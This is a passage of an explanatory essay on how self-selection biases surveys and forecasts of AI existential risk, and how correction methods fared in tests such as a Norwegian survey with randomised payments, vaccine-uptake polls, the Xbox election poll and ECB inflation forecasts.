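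Answers to another question also show how unusual the audience was. Before the event, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In earlier polls, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. Differences in wording can't explain the gap, but the polls were two to three years old by then, and only four of the 89 attendees were undergraduates.

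After the event, the average estimate was 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same. People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates the most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | −4 points |

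The study had no control group, but this matters less for an event of about an hour than for a longer study, because hardly any outside news could have reached the audience in that time. The rise is also unlikely to be due to chance. If people who changed their answers had been equally likely to move up or down, the probability of at least 29 of the 35 moving up would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

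A control group would still help explain why the estimates rose. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard a speaker argue for a danger may feel pressure to report a higher number, even anonymously. Half the audience could have heard an equally skilled speaker argue that the danger is small. If both halves had moved equally far towards their own speaker's view, the result would have reflected persuasion in general rather than the strength of the case for high risk.

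People familiar with the subject may have already heard the arguments and raised their estimates, which would explain the pattern in the table. But then they should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers, and the survey found no significant relationship between familiarity and estimates before the event. Perhaps the effect of hearing the arguments wears off, or familiar people had also heard good replies. Selection could also have hidden a real effect of familiarity. A newcomer who thought the danger absurd would probably have skipped a talk with this title, while someone who knew the debate well might have come to hear the other side. The newcomers in the room would then have been more worried than newcomers in general.

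The event's effect was also small compared with the audience's initial worry. It added about 6 points to an average that was already 34 points above the 16.2% that AI authors gave in 2023. If earlier reading explains most of that gap, it must have had a much larger effect than this event, which hardly moved people who already knew the subject well.

### Eight weeks of argument

After its 2022 tournament failed to bring the views of experts and superforecasters closer together, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive exchange in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this exchange an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

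The institute recruited 11 sceptics who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 concerned people whom it expected to put the probability above 10%, starting with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

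The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100.

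| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the project had no clear effect on them. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but mostly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six cited government and public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4, and one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, which the question didn't count. A control group that spent those weeks on something else would have shown how much the news alone changed estimates.

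The sceptics spent about two working weeks on the subject and seemed to understand the case for concern, so this is stronger evidence than the tournament's that their low estimates don't come from a lack of information. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as the other group did. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

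However, the institute chose the sceptics partly because their estimates had stayed low throughout the tournament, where they had already encountered some of the arguments. Anyone those arguments had persuaded to go above 1% was ineligible. Suppose 100 sceptics enter a tournament, 30 change their minds, and an organiser then picks 11 of the remaining 70 for a longer discussion. Those 11 will tend to be harder to persuade than the original 100, so the discussion could change nobody's mind even though the tournament changed 30 people's. The concerned participants had also had years to hear objections.

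Little change in belief may also be normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in them whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

The two groups agreed on more than their estimates for 2100 suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the median concerned participant. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

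Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to general outlooks. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and thought of what humans had done to less intelligent species. People probably hold these outlooks before they read about AI, so the outlooks could cause both interest in the subject and high estimates.

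### Philosophers who study religion

Philosophers of religion, like specialists in existential risk, may have chosen their field because of what they already believed. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz, 2018) compares three earlier surveys, in which 61% to 73% of philosophers of religion and 12% to 24% of other philosophers were theists. De Cruz then asked 139 philosophers of religion why they had chosen the field and how their beliefs had changed. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list and blogs, so they were self-selected too.

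Many of them held religious beliefs before they specialised. When asked why they had specialised, 43.9% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience, and 33.1% mentioned philosophical interest, though people could give several reasons. Some of the first group were atheists who wanted to understand a faith they had lost.

Studying the subject also changed beliefs in both directions. Seventeen respondents had gone from religious belief to atheism or agnosticism, often after encountering philosophical objections to theism as undergraduates, and 13 had gone the other way. De Cruz notes that former believers made up a much larger share of the atheists and agnostics than former nonbelievers did of the theists. But we would expect this if most people in the field began as believers. If we assume that everyone without a recorded change always held their present view, we can also use the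 counts of current theists, atheists and agnostics to compare respondents by starting belief.

| | Kept their view | Changed sides | Share who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began as believers | 74 | 12 | 14% |
| Began as atheists or agnostics | 21 | 11 | 34% |

On these figures, 73% of the 118 were believers at the start and 72% are now. The changes in belief almost cancel out, so theists are a large majority in the field because of who entered it and who stayed.

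In the same figures, nonbelievers changed sides more than twice as often as believers, which could mean that study moves people towards theism. At those rates, a group of philosophers that was 15% theist would become about 42% theist. But the rates cover only people who are still in the field. Suppose 100 atheists take up the philosophy of religion and 10 become believers. If all 10 converts stay and only 20 of the other 90 do, a third of those left will be converts, although only a tenth of the original group changed their minds. The rates also omit believers who lost their faith and then lost interest in the subject.

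Specialising may also affect how philosophers judge arguments. According to First Things' *Arguments for Believers*, De Cruz at first thought an earlier survey showed mainly confirmation bias, with theists and atheists each favouring arguments for their own side. A closer analysis suggested that being a philosopher of religion also made a difference. The analysis can't show whether that difference came from what specialists learned or from whatever led them to specialise.

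The parallel with existential risk fails in at least one important way, because many philosophers of religion grew up with their belief and met the arguments years later, whereas few people grow up believing that AI will destroy humanity. The book that first persuades someone of the danger may also bring them into the field. A specialist who held a high estimate before taking the job may therefore still have got it from studying the arguments. New evidence also arrives faster in AI risk, where specialists can revise their estimates as they watch what AI systems do, while the main arguments about God's existence change slowly.

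Few specialists could accurately recall their estimates from before their first serious reading. An introductory course on AI risk with more applicants than places could avoid this problem by asking all applicants for an estimate, allocating the places by lottery, and asking everyone again a year later. The applicants would still be self-selected, but the lottery would show how much studying the subject changes the estimates of the kind of people who enter the field.

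## Tests of correction methods where the true answer is known

Nobody will know for decades whether correcting an estimate of existential risk made it more accurate. But analysts apply the same corrections to surveys about jobs, vaccines and elections, where they can check the results against official records. These checks show how well a correction recovers a whole population's answers from self-selected replies. Inflation forecasts can be used to test the other target, forecast accuracy, because each quarter's inflation figure shows whether a correction brought the aggregate forecast closer to what happened.

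### A survey with complete records

In April 2020, soon after Norway locked down against COVID-19, the national statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to a survey about work, 92% of them online. In *Selection in Surveys* (2021), Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues linked the online sample to official records of jobs and earnings. The records covered everyone invited, so they could see how the people who replied differed from those who didn't.

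The agency had also randomly assigned people different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 for completing the survey. The response rate was 45.7% among people offered nothing and 51.6% among those offered a high chance (7% or 10%). The rate for a third group, offered a 1% or 5% chance, was in between. The table compares the first two groups' respondents with everyone invited, before and after weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status.

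| | Everyone invited | Unpaid | Unpaid, weighted | High payment | High payment, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings before lockdown | $3,096 | $3,666 | $3,389 | $4,030 | $3,622 |
| Employed before lockdown | 56.7% | 62.9% | 60.2% | 67.5% | 64.1% |
| Employed after lockdown | 49.4% | 57.1% | 53.5% | 57.7% | 51.6% |
| Lost employment | 9.1% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Lost over a fifth of earnings | 14.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% | 16.2% | 19.5% |

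Errors of this size can hide a real change. Employment fell by 7 percentage points after the lockdown, but someone who knew that 57% of adults had jobs before it, and then read that 58% of the highly paid respondents had jobs after it, would have concluded that employment had held steady.

Dutz and colleagues stress that weighting can make such errors worse. In the high-payment group, it raised the error for lost employment from 2.1 points to 4.6. But in the unpaid group, it brought every estimate in the table closer to the truth and removed a little under half of the error in earnings and employment. Weighting by features of people's municipalities, such as median income, had almost no effect.

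### How random payments reveal selection

Because the agency assigned payments at random, the groups should have been alike on average before anyone replied. If replying had nothing to do with people's answers, the groups' average answers should also have matched, whatever their response rates. But 7.5% of respondents in the unpaid group said they had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% in the high-payment group. An analyst can make this comparison without official records.

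The comparison also shows what kind of people the payment brought in. Of every 1,000 people invited without payment, 457 replied, and about 34 of those had applied for benefits. With the high payment, 516 replied and about 54 had applied. If the payment put nobody off, the 59 extra respondents account for the 20 extra applicants, so about a third of them had applied. In general:

average answer of the added respondents = (r₁m₁ − r₀m₀) / (r₁ − r₀)

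Here r₁ and r₀ are the response rates with and without payment, and m₁ and m₀ are the corresponding average answers. The calculation also assumes that payment doesn't change what people say. That assumption seems to hold in Norway, where 98% of answers about unemployment benefits matched the official records, with little difference between payment groups.

By the same method, the added respondents' earnings before the lockdown come to about $6,800 a month, nearly twice those of people who would have replied without payment. Yet the two groups didn't differ significantly in age, sex, schooling or immigration status, so weighting by those traits was unlikely to correct for the difference in earnings.

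These estimates are very rough, and one implies that 102% of the added respondents had jobs before the lockdown. Chance also seems to have exaggerated the contrast. Among everyone invited, including people who never replied, those offered the high payment happened to earn about $280 a month more than those offered nothing. Subtracting $280 from the average for respondents offered the high payment lowers the estimate for the added respondents to about $4,400. The payment probably did attract higher earners, but the difference may have been much smaller than the headline figure.

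Few researchers run this test, although many already pay their respondents. Dutz and colleagues reviewed papers from five leading economics journals and found that 52% of the surveys researchers had run themselves offered some incentive, but only two papers had randomised it. AI Impacts' $50 pilot was a much smaller experiment of this kind.

### Why the standard corrections failed

Dutz and colleagues applied the standard corrections to the respondents' data alone and compared the results with the records. Worst-case bounds put employment before the lockdown between 30% and 83%. Using the random payments narrowed the range only to 34–83%.

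Stronger assumptions gave narrower answers that were badly wrong. People who replied only when offered money earned more than people who replied unpaid. Assuming that people who refused even the money earned more still gives average earnings between $5,813 and $8,463, but the true figure was $3,096. Extending the trend in a straight line gave an employment rate of 77%, and Heckman's selection model gave 83%. The uncorrected average for unpaid respondents was 63%, much closer to the true rate of 57%.

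Reminders had the opposite effect to payments. Among people offered no payment, those who replied in the first week had earned an average of $3,746 a month, and 65% had been employed. Those who replied only after a reminder on 27 April had earned $3,244, and 55% had been employed.

Dutz and colleagues suggest that people fail to reply for two reasons. Some, who may be busy people with good jobs, see the invitation and decide it isn't worth their time. Others, who may have weaker ties to the labour market, never see it. Payments bring in the first kind and reminders bring in the second. In the unpaid group, the people who never replied had earned only about $2,500 on average, so the trend from reminders pointed in the right direction and the trend from payments pointed in the wrong one.

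A simple correction would therefore have worked quite well. Assuming that everyone who never replied resembled the people who replied after the reminder would have given an employment estimate of about 59%, 2 points too high. This is encouraging for methods that extrapolate from late respondents, such as the one Harris and colleagues used in Wisconsin. But an analyst without the records would have seen two trends in opposite directions and had no good way to choose between them.

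### A model with two reasons for not replying

Dutz and colleagues then built a model in which each person has a minimum payment they would accept for taking part and may see the invitation early, late or never. The data give average answers for people who reply early or late, with or without payment. The model has to extrapolate to people who would refuse every payment offered and people who never see the invitation.

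On its own, the model doesn't narrow the worst-case bounds. To get useful answers, Dutz and colleagues assumed that the effects of price and timing add up, that a person's price is unrelated to when they see the invitation, and that 40% of people never saw it. They chose 40% after consulting the agency's survey staff and found that values from 32% to 48% gave largely similar results. They also assumed that the trends among respondents, upward with price and downward with delay, continued among everyone else.

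Under these assumptions, the bounds contained the truth for five of six outcomes, while comparable bounds from the model with a single kind of reluctance contained it for none. Assuming that answers change linearly with price narrowed the bounds further. The bounds on average earnings after the lockdown became $2,342 to $3,546, and the true figure was $2,981.

For earnings before the lockdown, though, the narrower bounds were $4,171 to $4,376. They miss the true value by more than $1,000, while the unpaid respondents' raw average misses it by $570. The model also estimated that 16.5% of people had lost over a fifth of their earnings. Dutz and colleagues compare this with a true value of 16.2%, but their table of official records gives 14.8%. The model is clearly better than the older selection models, but not clearly better than making no correction. Dutz and colleagues designed it after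 seeing how the other methods had failed on the same survey, so it needs a test on new data.

In surveys about existential risk, it could matter a great deal whether people who didn't respond declined the invitation or never saw it. Suppose 15% of AI researchers reply and put the risk at 16% on average, while those who see the invitation and decline would average 5%. If everyone saw it, the mean for all the researchers is 6.7%. If 80% never saw it, and their views are like those of the people who did, the mean is 13.3%. Most people invited to take AI Impacts' 2023 survey never opened the questionnaire, and nobody knows how many of them had read the email.

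The reminder method transfers less well to forecasts because, as Dutz and colleagues note, beliefs about future events, unlike last month's earnings, can change while a survey is open.

### Vaccine surveys and Xbox polls

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys of Americans with the official count of adults who had received a first dose of a Covid vaccine. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, was 17 percentage points too high by mid-May 2021. A Census Bureau survey, with about 75,000 responses per round, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people was only 4.2 points too high.

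All three surveys used weights. The Facebook survey's weights left out education, and in March people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample but 39% of adults. This omission can't fully explain the errors, because the Census Bureau did weight by education, as well as by race, age, sex and state. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political partisanship contributed, since it is related to both vaccination and answering surveys. Neither of the big surveys recorded partisanship, and US census agencies aren't allowed to ask about it.

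Recruitment seems to have mattered more than weighting. Ipsos draws its panel from random postal addresses and gives tablets to people without internet access. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one of the March Ipsos polls by age and gender alone, the result was about 2 points too high, while the Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time.

The errors of the big surveys also grew from a few points in January to double digits in May. Errors can grow like this even if the relative response rates of different groups stay the same. Suppose worried researchers are always three times as likely to answer a survey as the rest, and their share of the field rises from 10% to 25%. Their share of respondents then rises from 25% to 50%, so a real increase of 15 points looks like one of 25. In principle, this could exaggerate growth in concern between two rounds of the same expert survey.

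In other cases changes are easier to estimate than levels, as *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found for the Facebook survey, even though the Indian version overstated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points. The smaller Indian survey, which weighted by education, income and rural residence among other traits, still overstated it by an average of 14 points.

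Weighting worked much better for an even less representative sample. In the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, nearly 350,000 people answered a poll on the Xbox gaming console. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people under 30 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. Wang, Rothschild and colleagues adjusted them using multilevel regression with post-stratification in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. Their estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of Barack Obama's actual share, and the median error across the states was 1.8 points.

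The analysts of the Xbox poll asked each respondent which party they identified with and how they had voted in 2008. They also used exit polls of 101,638 people in 2008 to estimate how common each combination of traits was among voters. In *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues call these political traits strong predictors of how people intended to vote.

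Suppose half the electorate voted for Obama last time, and 90% of those people and 10% of the others support him now. If past Obama voters make up only a fifth of a sample, raw support is 26%, and weighting by past vote corrects it to 50%. Even if selection within the two groups lowers measured support by 3 points in each, the weighted estimate is still 47%. A strong predictor like past vote helps this much because people who voted the same way last time mostly agree now, which limits how much selection within each group can bias the estimate.

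The Xbox result comes from a single election, and Wang and colleagues published their method after the votes had been counted. But it suggests that surveys of AI researchers lack the data needed for a similar correction. Their organisers know everyone's employer and country, which hardly predict opinions about risk, and don't know what non-respondents used to think.

One nearly complete survey of AI researchers' opinions could supply this missing trait for years. Pollsters running later surveys could ask volunteers what they had thought at the time of that survey or, better, look up their original answers. They could then weight the volunteers so that these earlier opinions match the nearly complete survey's results. This weighting would also help after dramatic news. The statistician Andrew Gelman has found that many swings in election polls occur because supporters of a candidate who is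 doing well become more willing to respond. An alarming AI incident could similarly make worried researchers more willing to respond, even if nobody's opinion had changed.

Organisers could also test their weights on something they already know, such as the share of people on the invitation list who signed a public letter about AI risk. If the weighted share of signers among respondents were far above the true share, the weights would be inadequate for opinions about risk as well. A match would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the weights could still fail to correct answers to other questions.

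Even a weighting method that passed this test would only recover what researchers believe. What voters say they will do is close to being the outcome of an election, but AI researchers' opinions don't decide whether a catastrophe happens, though they may influence it.

### Forecasters who come and go

The European Central Bank regularly asks professional forecasters how likely they think different rates of inflation are. More than 130 have taken part, but many skip rounds or stop responding for long periods. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (Johnson, Luciani and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasters who take part more often tend to make smaller errors, so the answers aren't missing at random.

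Absences can also move the average even when nobody has changed their mind. If three forecasters expect inflation of 2%, 2% and 5%, the average is 3%. If the third skips the next round, the average falls to 2%. But if that forecaster has usually been about 3 points above the others, the analyst has good reason to think they would still have said about 5%.

Johnson and colleagues build this reasoning into a statistical model. For each absent forecaster, it estimates a probability distribution for what they would have said, based on how their forecasts relate to those of the people who replied. As actual inflation figures arrive, the model also updates the weight given to each forecaster. Its forecasts were more accurate than a simple average, especially when inflation was volatile and many forecasters were coming and going. However, the main test used only the 16 forecasters with the most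 submissions, so it provides little evidence about those who seldom took part.

The first part of this method would work for a standing panel on existential risk. If a panellist who has always said 30% skips a round, the organisers can keep an estimate of that person's view in the aggregate, so that the average doesn't fall just because they were absent. The organisers could do the same for people who drop out of a tournament after making a first forecast. The method can't correct for people who never joined, because they have no earlier answers.

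The second part needs known outcomes. With 40 quarters of inflation forecasts, an analyst can compare each forecast with the result and learn whether the forecaster who expects high inflation is usually right. Forty quarters of human extinction forecasts provide no such outcomes, so the analyst can't tell whether a panellist who says 30% deserves more weight than one who says 1%.

Forecasters can also select themselves question by question. Geopolitical tournaments often let people choose which questions to forecast, and their choices affect their track records. Suppose two equally skilled people each have an average squared error of 0.05 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones. If one answers eight easy questions and two hard ones, while the other answers two easy and eight hard, their overall averages are 0.08 and 0.17, and the second person's judgement looks much worse.

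Comparing each person with everyone else who answered the same question removes this difference. This comparison doesn't help if people answer only the questions they know a lot about, because their records will then overstate how well they would do on other questions. A tournament could measure this by assigning everyone some questions at random and comparing their accuracy on those and on the questions they chose. If people did much worse on the assigned questions, a good record on self-chosen questions would be a weak reason to trust someone's estimate of existential risk.
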